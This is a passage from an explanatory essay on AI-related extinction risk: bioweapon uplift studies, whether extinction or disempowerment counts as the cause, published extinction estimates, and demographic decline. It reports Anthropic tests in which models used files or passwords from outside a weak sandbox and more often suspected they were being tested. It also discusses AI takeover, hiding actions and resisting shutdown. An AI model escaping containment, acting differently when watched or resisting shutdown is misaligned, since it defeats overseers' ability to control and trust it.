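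Other results slightly favoured the AI group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant in the full group, and it got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

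One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the models had often given bad advice, so a lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

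Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a bigger benefit. This is reasonable, but novices might still fail to follow better advice successfully. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never a reliable defence, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

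People who already have those skills may be a more pressing concern. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, describes five cases, all involving researchers outside the United States, and says Anthropic banned their accounts. The experts it quotes say that AI still can't make such work easy for ordinary people. Research that looks dangerous to a company may have an innocent purpose, because harmful and legitimate projects often use similar methods.

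Anthropic's tests of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had mixed results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

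Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to develop new biological or chemical weapons. thezvi agrees but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic had also updated the threshold by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so "below the threshold" doesn't mean quite the same thing from one report to the next. The widely available version of the model blocks most biology research requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and organisations have to apply for the less restricted one.

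All of this concerns whether AI could help someone cause an outbreak, which could kill a huge number of people and still be very far from extinction. Laboratory trials and panels of expert graders don't measure the obstacle RAND identified, which is reaching communities that have cut themselves off. Better advice for novices therefore raises the risk of a terrible pandemic much more clearly than the risk of extinction.

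There is less evidence that AI systems would start such an attack themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever begun a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen on its own. According to the safety report summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), present systems also cannot make humanity lose control, and would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown to do so.

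AI models sometimes exceed the limits that people set. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 problems in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the problems could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. But the newer model also suspected more often that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

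### What counts as the cause?

If a building's owner removes the sprinklers to save money and a fire later kills everyone inside, the fire is the proximate cause, because it killed them directly, and removing the sprinklers was an enabling condition, because it let the fire spread. Both contributed to the deaths, so it would be strange to ask which one was responsible. In much the same way, war could be the proximate cause of human extinction and disempowerment an enabling condition.

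Suppose that AI systems run every army and economy, people have no say in either, and two groups of systems fight a war that makes Earth uninhabitable. War is the immediate cause of the extinction, but if people would have stopped the war had they been in charge, their loss of power also helped to cause it. Classifying the deaths only by weapon would leave out the role of disempowerment.

Critch answers the redundancy objection with a third rule, under which the point of no return determines the cause. If people suddenly lose control of an AI system, and the system then builds an industry that kills them, he counts the loss of control as the cause because afterwards people can do nothing to prevent their deaths. By the same logic, a war that broke out long after people had irreversibly handed over their armies would count as a result of the handover, even if the war lasted only a week.

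The choice of rule makes a large difference. Take 100 imaginary worlds in which humanity dies out because of AI. In 40, a fast event kills everyone while people still run their economies and states. In 45, people lose control first and a fast event kills them later. In 15, they lose control and then die because the machine economy takes their land or ruins their climate. Assume also that if people had kept control, they would have prevented 30 of the 45 later fast events and all 15 slow extinctions.

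| Rule for blaming disempowerment | Worlds that count |
|---|---|
| The machine economy directly killed people | 15 |
| People would have survived if they had kept control | 45 |
| People had already lost control when they died | 60 |

The worlds are the same in every row. Someone who thinks extinction would come mainly through other routes and someone who thinks disempowerment is the main danger could agree about every event and disagree only about how to label it.

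The figure of 60 is too high because it includes 15 worlds in which people would have died anyway. Being present beforehand is not enough to make something a cause, since electricity would also be present before nearly every extinction involving AI. The figure of 15 is too low for anyone who wants to know whether keeping control would save lives. The middle rule is the most useful but also the hardest to apply, because it requires guessing what people would have done with the power they had lost.

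That guess shouldn't be too generous to people. They have always run their own governments, and they have still started wars and failed to stop pandemics. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, human leaders set the rules for retaliation, and in the story about individuals, the people who want everyone dead are human. Taking power away from such people could make extinction less likely if whoever received it were more careful. Disempowerment could therefore prevent some extinctions as well as cause others, and a list of the worlds in which humanity died would leave out the ones it prevented.

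### What each reading implies for prevention

Anyone worried mainly about the immediate causes of extinction will try to make each kind of attack harder. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and considers it irresponsible.

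RAND warns that no single safeguard will stop every biological attacker. It recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of the materials needed, detection of misuse, and plans for deterrence and response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

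These measures have the advantage that they work against human attackers and AI systems alike, and would be worthwhile even if neither ever threatened the whole species. But someone has to keep paying for the laboratories, inspecting the factories and acting on the warnings. If governments stopped depending on people, they might let these protections lapse, or keep them only for diseases that interfered with production. (Machines don't catch anything.)

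People who see disempowerment as the enabling condition will therefore want to act earlier, while humans still have the leverage to insist on protection. The commenter who raised the redundancy objection asked Critch how industries that serve people could keep favourable laws in place without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people have to keep some of that power. He sees health care as one area where people still have it, because they are the customers.

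Keeping people necessary to some part of the machine economy, such as power supply or chip-making, would help with both dangers. An AI system that killed its maintenance workers would then fail too, and workers who could switch off the electricity would have bargaining power that voters alone might lack. But relying on people would be slower and more expensive than full automation, so competition would push countries to automate fully unless their rivals also kept people necessary.

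## How do published estimates divide extinction from disempowerment?

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe combine extinction with outcomes that people would survive. Greenblatt separates them in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, the chance that everyone would die is around 25%.

He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if AI systems, without their consent, alter them so drastically that they become someone else. He counts people who agree to become software as alive.

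### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

He starts with deaths from industrial expansion, which even a slight motive to keep people alive might prevent. He puts the chance that the AI systems have such a motive at 85%, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at about 20%. The chance that they have the motive and it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

He then allows a 30% chance that the systems care much more strongly, which would probably save people even where a slight motive wouldn't. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, so people are protected in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of cases. In the other 28%, some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%. He puts the chance of extinction by this route at 15%, but doesn't explain the drop from 25%.

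He adds 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself. The three figures sum to 24%. If the causes are independent, a simple sum counts some cases twice, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

Rounding this to 25% is reasonable for notes that Greenblatt himself calls low-effort.

To estimate deaths, he assumes that about 35% of people die in the cases that stop short of extinction. The expected share of humanity killed is then

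0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

or around half. The 35% fits his other figures fairly well. They imply that, short of extinction, industry kills about a sixth of people and the takeover about a fifth, which leaves roughly two thirds alive. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which almost nobody dies.

All of these figures assume a takeover. Someone who thought a takeover 20% likely would put extinction by this route at 5%. The figures don't apply directly to gradual disempowerment.

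### Which inputs matter

A reader of the notes accepts the structure of the argument but can't put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly about humans above 10–15%. The reader gives about 1% to preferences that AI systems pick up in training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum universe, and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

A simple formula, which is not Greenblatt's own, shows how much this matters. The chance of extinction through industry is

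[1 − *c* × (1 − *f*)] × *k*,

where *c* is the chance that AI systems care slightly, *f* is the chance that slight caring isn't enough, and *k* is the share of unprotected cases in which everyone dies. Greenblatt's figures are 85% for *c* and 15% for *f*, and they imply about 54% for *k*. The table changes one or two inputs at a time and treats the three causes of extinction as independent.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Extinction through industry | Extinction from any cause |
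|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Extinction from a motive to kill is 8%, not 4% | 15% | 26% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself is 10%, not 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Slight caring fails half the time | 31% | 37% |
| Slight caring is 15% likely, not 85% | 47% | 52% |
| Slight caring is 15% likely, and everyone dies in 90% of unprotected cases | 79% | 80% |

Doubling either of the smaller causes adds only three or four percentage points. Using the reader's figure for slight caring instead of Greenblatt's more than doubles the result. The last row is probably closer to what the reader has in mind, because Greenblatt also expects that AI systems with full power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone. The fourth row is relevant to gradual disempowerment, because competition between AI systems could make slight caring fail more often.

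Greenblatt thinks the answer shouldn't much affect what people do, even if it moved from 10% to 90%, since a takeover would be terrible either way. That seems right for someone trying to prevent a takeover, but less convincing for someone deciding whether to work on making AI systems slightly kinder in case a takeover happens.

### Critch's two routes to extinction

Critch is far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. Of the remaining 85 percentage points, he attributes 50 to industrial dehumanization and 35 to an early loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

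He puts the point of no return before 2030 for 28 of the 35 points, with everyone dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, he puts it between 2030 and 2040 for 40 of the 50 points, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Because the two figures add up to 85%, the second is higher than it looks. If humanity survives the first danger, which Critch thinks 65% likely, the chance that industrial dehumanization then kills everyone is 50 ÷ 65, or about 77%. For the four-step chain (lost influence, lost means of life, no protector, no survivors) to have a probability of 77%, each step would need an average probability of about 94%, given the ones before it. That is hard to accept for the last two steps, since a single refuge might break the chain. (Armed conflict, which Critch includes in this route, might make the second step unnecessary, but not the fourth.)

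Critch's main reason for the 50% is that he expects a small but increasingly powerful minority to tolerate the process. He doesn't calculate the figure from smaller estimates. He bases his forecast of when AGI will arrive on years of AI research and more than a decade of private forecasting practice, which other people can't easily check. He presents the 85% as a forecast that he hopes people will change, so humanity's survival wouldn't necessarily prove him wrong.

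His numbers distinguish two ways of dying out but don't separate extinction from disempowerment, because the 15% includes both people who survive without any power and people who keep control.

### Doom, and disempowerment as a separate number

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but he isn't estimating extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable to Critch's 85%. In his interview with Wiblin, one of his examples of doom is a future in which AI systems force people to become software, as poor copies that nobody ever runs. His figure covers both sudden and gradual loss of control.

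Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom also depends heavily on his values. Wiblin asks what the figure would be if a dynamic future full of competing intelligent beings counted as good, even if people today don't find it beautiful. Duvenaud answers 5–10%, which is the chance he gives to a stable ruling power getting its values mostly wrong. The figure falls by a factof about ten, though his view of what will happen hasn't changed. He thinks that he and his family dying, along with most of humanity, would be so bad that he would almost count it as doom whatever came afterwards.

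Assuming AGI arrives in the next few years, one forum commenter puts the chance of disempowerment at 90% and the chance of extinction at 30%. These add up to 120%, so the two outcomes must overlap. If every extinction also counts as disempowerment, there is a 60% chance that people are disempowered but survive, and a third of disempowerments end in extinction. If the overlap is only 20 percentage points, the smallest possible, that share falls to 22% (20 ÷ 90).

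Greenblatt's 25% lies between those two values, but the agreement is weak evidence. Both estimates are intuitions from people in similar online communities, and they start from different assumptions. The commenter attributes most of the extinction risk to misuse of AI and to rogue systems that would later regret what they did or that don't represent the wider AI civilisation. Neither estimate is about people slowly losing their food or land.

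### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The results came out in September 2026, but researchers answered the questions in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

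The survey still puts extinction and severe disempowerment in one question. The 2023 version, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

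A researcher who gives 9% to extinction and 1% to survivable disempowerment answers 10%, as does one who gives the reverse. The average for extinction alone could therefore be anywhere from zero to the full mean of 18.3%. Respondents also have to decide what counts as "similarly" severe. Someone who expects people to live comfortably on dividends forever, with no say in anything important, might answer 90% or close to zero, depending on whether they count that outcome. AI Impacts could remove most of this ambiguity by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately.

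The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion. The mean rose by about two percentage points. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question. People tend to choose round numbers, so the median would have been a lower round number if a few more respondents had chosen it. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but for a differently worded outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

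AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and nobody knows what the other 90% would have said. If their average estimate were 5%, the mean for the whole group would be about 6%, but they might equally have been more worried than those who responded. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

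Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 round framed the question. Other answers show that wording can matter a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

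The answers are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents thought slower development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so some of the difference may not reflect a change in opinion.

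In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults separately about destruction and loss of control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least 10% therefore considered loss of control likely but not destruction. But these are shares of people who chose the word "likely", and a person who chose it might have had 30% or 90% in mind.

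### Forecasting tournaments

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) exchanged arguments over several months and revised their forecasts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century at nearly 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the arguments did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

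The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. It took place before ChatGPT's release, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In late spring 2026, the institute asked experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive.

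*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold for catastrophe, with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Over three anonymous rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The table shows how many of today's roughly 8.2 billion people would have to die to meet each definition.

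| Estimate | Outcome | Deaths required |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction within 300 years of a takeover | Everyone |
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 99.99994% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 10% of people killed | 820 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | "Catastrophic" harm | One million, or none if the loss is financial |
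| AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Everyone, or possibly no one |
| Duvenaud | Almost everything he values destroyed | Possibly no one |

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody can test estimates of the chance of human extinction the way they can test a weather forecaster's, by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Human extinction hasn't happened, and nobody would be left to check the estimates if it did. There is also no record of other species that built machines more capable than themselves. Forecasters can show skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that doesn't guarantee good judgement about an event with no precedent.

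Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives more than 10% over the same period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

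The meaning of such figures depends heavily on the period they cover. A 10% chance per decade is about 1% a year, or about 54% by 2100 if the rate stayed constant. It probably wouldn't, since AI might become much safer or much more dangerous. But Hubinger's 10% still reflects far more alarm than a 10% chance spread over the rest of the century would.

People who volunteer an estimate may also worry more than their colleagues. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, and that those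 with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

People who attended a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the two years between the surveys and a small change in wording may explain part of the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. This optimism could lead them to expect powerful AI too soon, though its effect on their estimates of extinction is less obvious.

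The estimates for extinction alone run from 0.38% to Critch's 85%. Averaging them would make little sense because they cover different periods and some assume that AGI or a takeover has already happened. Greenblatt's estimate is more useful than most because he shows his inputs. A reader who thinks AI systems are only 40% likely to care about people can put that into the formula above and get about 41% for extinction after a takeover. Readers can't adjust a survey median this way because it doesn't include the respondents' reasons.

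## Could falling birth rates end the human species?

If women have too few children to replace their own generation, the population will eventually die out unless something changes. At 1.5 children per woman, roughly the European average, today's population of billions would take about 1,400 years to shrink to a thousand people. Extinction through low births is therefore possible in theory, but only if every group of people on Earth keeps having small families for dozens of generations.

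### Birth rates now

Women worldwide had an average of 2.2 children in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2007, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). That is about the replacement level that the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate for the world.

Low fertility is no longer found mainly in rich countries. PLN-Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on the two economists' work, gives 2025 fertility rates of 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.52 in Brazil. Mexico's rate of 1.51 is below the 1.57 for non-Hispanic white women in the United States, although Mexico's income per person is only about 28% of the American level. Sub-Saharan Africa is the one major region where women still average more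 than two children, and fertility there has been falling for decades.

Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in ten years, IntelliNews reports, and its government has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in a single budget year. South Korea's rate has risen for two years in a row but is still only about 0.8.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and concluded that none of them explains the worldwide pattern of falling birth rates. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), they suggest that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also point out that children come in whole numbers, so a few different decisions can change the average a lot. For example, if one woman in a group of ten has no children, two have one, five have two and two have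 three, the average is 1.8. If the two women with three children had stopped at two, one of those with two had stopped at one, and another had had none, the average would be 1.3, even though the other six women made the same decisions as before.

### When will the world's population peak?

In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100, according to a summary by the research institute IISD. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%. A decade earlier, its estimate was 30%, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

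The 2024 edition is still the latest. Wood Mackenzie expected a new one in July 2026, but the UN Population Division hadn't listed one on its homepage by November. The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) says the UN has postponed it to 2027, partly because of aid cuts. (The Overpopulation Project is a campaign group, and the UN's homepage doesn't mention a postponement.)

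Other forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, projected a peak of 9.7 billion around 2064 and a fall to 8.8 billion by 2100, according to MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Their peak is close to the one in the UN's low-birth scenario, in which the population reaches 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie.

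Recent births suggest that the UN's central projection is too high. IntelliNews reports that 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. According to Wood Mackenzie, China's population is already 9.6 million below the 2024 projection. But even in the low-birth scenario, the world would have about as many people in 2100 as it did in 2011.

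Past projections of total population have been quite accurate. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was only about 3.6% off. This is less reassuring for the distant future, because most of the people who will be alive in 35 years have already been born. Projections over centuries depend almost entirely on assumptions about fertility. In 2004 the UN published a projection to 2300 in which the population settled at about 9 billion because the UN assumed that fertility would end up close to replacement.

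### Why decline starts late

Suppose a country has 300 people under 30, 200 aged 30 to 59, and 100 aged 60 to 89. Everyone has children at about 30 and dies at 90. Fertility then drops overnight to 1.5 children per woman. The replacement rate is about 2.1, so each new generation is about 71% (1.5 ÷ 2.1) the size of the one before.

Over the next 30 years the 300 young people have 214 children, and only the 100 oldest people die. The population therefore grows from 600 to 714, even though fertility is far below replacement. After 60 years it is 667, still larger than at the start. After 90 years it is 477, and from then on it shrinks by about 29% every generation.

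Demographers call this population momentum. Because of it, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to grow for another 30 years, even though they think fertility is already below replacement.

Momentum can also prolong a decline after fertility recovers. If the imaginary country returned to 2.1 children per woman after 60 years, its population would still fall from 667 to 459 before it levelled off, because by then it would have so few young adults. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) found the same effect for the whole world in *Long-term population projections*. If fertility starts to climb back to replacement in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If the climb starts in 2175, it settles somewhere between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility was before.

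### How long would it take?

If each generation is TFR ÷ 2.1 times the size of the last, where TFR is the total fertility rate, the number of generations needed to shrink from a population *N*₀ to a smaller one *N* is

*g* = ln(*N*₀ ÷ *N*) ÷ ln(2.1 ÷ TFR).

At a fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, the population would shrink from 8 billion to 1,000 in ln(8,000,000) ÷ ln(1.4), or about 47 generations. At 30 years each, that is roughly 1,400 years. The table gives rounded results for other rates. These figures ignore population momentum, so the real dates would be later.

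| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years to 1 billion | Generations to 1,000 people | Years to 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 400 | 103 | 3,100 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 190 | 47 | 1,400 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 110 | 28 | 850 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 80 | 21 | 640 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 60 | 16 | 490 |

Even if the whole world had South Korea's birth rate from tomorrow, the population would take nearly five centuries to fall to a thousand people, whereas most forecasts of an AI catastrophe cover decades.

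Spears and colleagues used a much more detailed model, which follows people of each age in each country. They took the UN's central projection to 2100, then let every country drift towards the same fertility rate while life expectancy rose to 100. At 1.2 children per woman, the world has 1 billion people in 2340 and half as many 40 years later. The simple formula gives a halving time of 37 years, so it gets the speed of the decline about right. But it starts the decline too early, because in the detailed model momentum, slow convergence and long lives delay it by about two centuries. Another 25 generations after 2340 would bring the population down to 1,000 in about 3080.

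Spears and colleagues don't study what happens if the population declines to a very small size. They say that demographers didn't design this kind of model for that case.

### The claim that 2.1 children aren't enough

Chance matters more as a population gets smaller. In a country of millions, childless women and mothers of five roughly balance out, but in a village with three young couples, all the babies might be boys.

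In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that because of such accidents, women need to average more than 2.7 children, not 2.1, for a population to avoid extinction. Their model starts with one woman and one man. Each woman's number of children is drawn from a Poisson distribution, a standard way to describe chance counts around an average. With an average of two, 14% of women have no children. Each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and in the basic version all of them live long enough to have children. The line ends when a generation has no males or no females.

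Cuaresma and colleagues ran this simulation 100 times with an average of 2.1 children. In 94 runs, the line died out within 20 generations without ever reaching ten people. In the other six, it kept growing. With an average of 2.05 children, only one line in 100 survived.

Those six surviving lines are hard to reconcile with the threshold. Cuaresma and colleagues say that extinction is certain below 2.7 and describe the survivors as exceptions. But if extinction were certain at 2.1, lines wouldn't keep growing at that rate, and a line that has grown to thousands of people is unlikely to die out by chance.

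The figure of 2.7 seems to answer a narrower question. Suppose a woman's daughters can have children only if she also has at least one son. If she has *b* children on average, half of them girls, the average number of daughters who can continue the line is

(*b* ÷ 2) × (1 − e^(−*b*/2)).

This equals one, the break-even point, when *b* is almost exactly 2.7, so 2.7 is the right threshold if women can have children only with men from their own family. In any actual community, a woman without brothers can have children with a man from another family. A large population in this model then needs only slightly more than two children per woman, and chance threatens a group's survival only while the group is small.

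Even a small population is unlikely to die out by chance. If a single couple has a 6% chance of founding a lasting line at 2.1 children per woman, as in the simulations, the chance that 100 separate couples all fail is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The odds of survival would be better still if children of different couples could marry one another.

Cuaresma and colleagues say extinction isn't an immediate issue for countries with large populations, and they present the model as more relevant to isolated communities and endangered species. They do claim that almost everyone's family line will end, but this depends on the same assumption that families are closed. In reality, a grandchild has four grandparents and continues all four lines.

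Their model helps explain the very end of a long decline. If people still had too few children when only a few hundred were left, a run of bad luck could wipe them out well before the average rate of decline would. *Living on the edge*, which models the disappearance of the Neanderthals, treats a population of fewer than 5,000 as already extinct. Using 5,000 instead of 1,000 as the end point only shortens the decline at 1.5 children per woman from 47 generations to 42.

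Child mortality could matter more. Cuaresma and colleagues cite research showing that replacement fertility is about 3.3 children per woman where only 60% of people survive to have children. A surviving population that had lost modern medicine might need about 50% more births per woman than a modern one to stay the same size. But it might also have lost modern contraception, which would raise the birth rate.

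### Does anything bring fertility back?

Animals that become scarce often have more food each and raise more young, which stops the decline. In their 2025 book *After the Spike*, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso of the University of Texas at Austin argue that nothing similar happens automatically with people. Couples choose whether to have a child, or another one, and have no particular reason to care whether births match deaths worldwide. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick likewise find nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back to 2.1 children per woman. A shrinking population might make houses cheaper, but they consider the effect of house prices on fertility ambiguous, because high prices make renters poorer and owners richer.

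The best evidence is the average number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, because postponed births don't distort it. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears list 27 countries with reliable records where this average has fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950. It has not risen above two again in any of them. Japan's yearly fertility rate has been below replacement for about 50 years.

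Governments have tried to raise birth rates. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears conclude that policies to encourage births can greatly raise a single year's birth rate without much changing how many children women have over their lives. A bonus that persuades a couple to have their second child at 30 instead of 33 raises births now and lowers them three years later.

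The lack of a rebound in any of the 27 countries is strong evidence against a quick one, but much weaker evidence about the next thousand years. The women studied were born within a few decades of one another, so the record covers little more than one generation of mothers. The countries also share much of the same technology and culture, so they aren't 27 independent tests.

At a fertility rate of 1.5, extinction would take 47 generations in a row without a lasting recovery. If each generation had a 10% chance of one, the chance of no recovery in 47 generations would be 0.9⁴⁷, or 0.7%. But the statisticians Raftery and Ševčíková, whom Geruso and Spears cite, think there is a 90% chance that global fertility will stay below replacement until 2300. That is about nine generations, so it implies roughly a 1% chance of recovery in each. If that rate never changed, the chance of no recovery in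 47 generations would be 58%. Nobody has evidence that it would stay constant for so long. It could fall if people get used to small families and organise their lives around them, which the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues call a "low fertility trap". It could also rise if a society of a few million people began to worry about its survival.

The blogger Scott Alexander says it is false that low birth rates will cause human extinction. Geruso and Spears don't really defend that claim. They write that there is "something silly about following the projection down forever", and they doubt that the mathematics would hold until the last couple had only one child. They do think a long period of depopulation is likely, and they object to people who assume that it will fix itself.

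### Could large families inherit the Earth?

Even if most people have few children, some groups have many, and their children may do the same. If so, those groups would make up a growing share of the population until average fertility rose again.

One version of this argument relies on genes. *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* (First Things, 2013) describes a paper in which Jason Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that traits favouring larger families would become more common, and that fertility would usually return to above replacement within a few generations. They saw a recent rise in fertility in rich countries as the beginning of this. Fertility has since fallen in most of the world, so the rise wasn't the start of a broad recovery, but the few generations they allowed haven't passed yet.

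Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, base their argument on culture instead. In their model, parents put effort into passing their way of life on to their children. Religious groups that have many children and keep most of them in the faith become a larger share of the population, and eventually make the whole population grow. Such a group can average four children per woman even in a country that averages 1.5. Galiani and Sosa conclude that extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country.

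The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) finds it plausible that such groups would grow as a share of the population. But it doubts the comparison between Galiani and Sosa's two models, one calibrated to the United States and one to the world, because the models use different measures from different points in time and make different assumptions.

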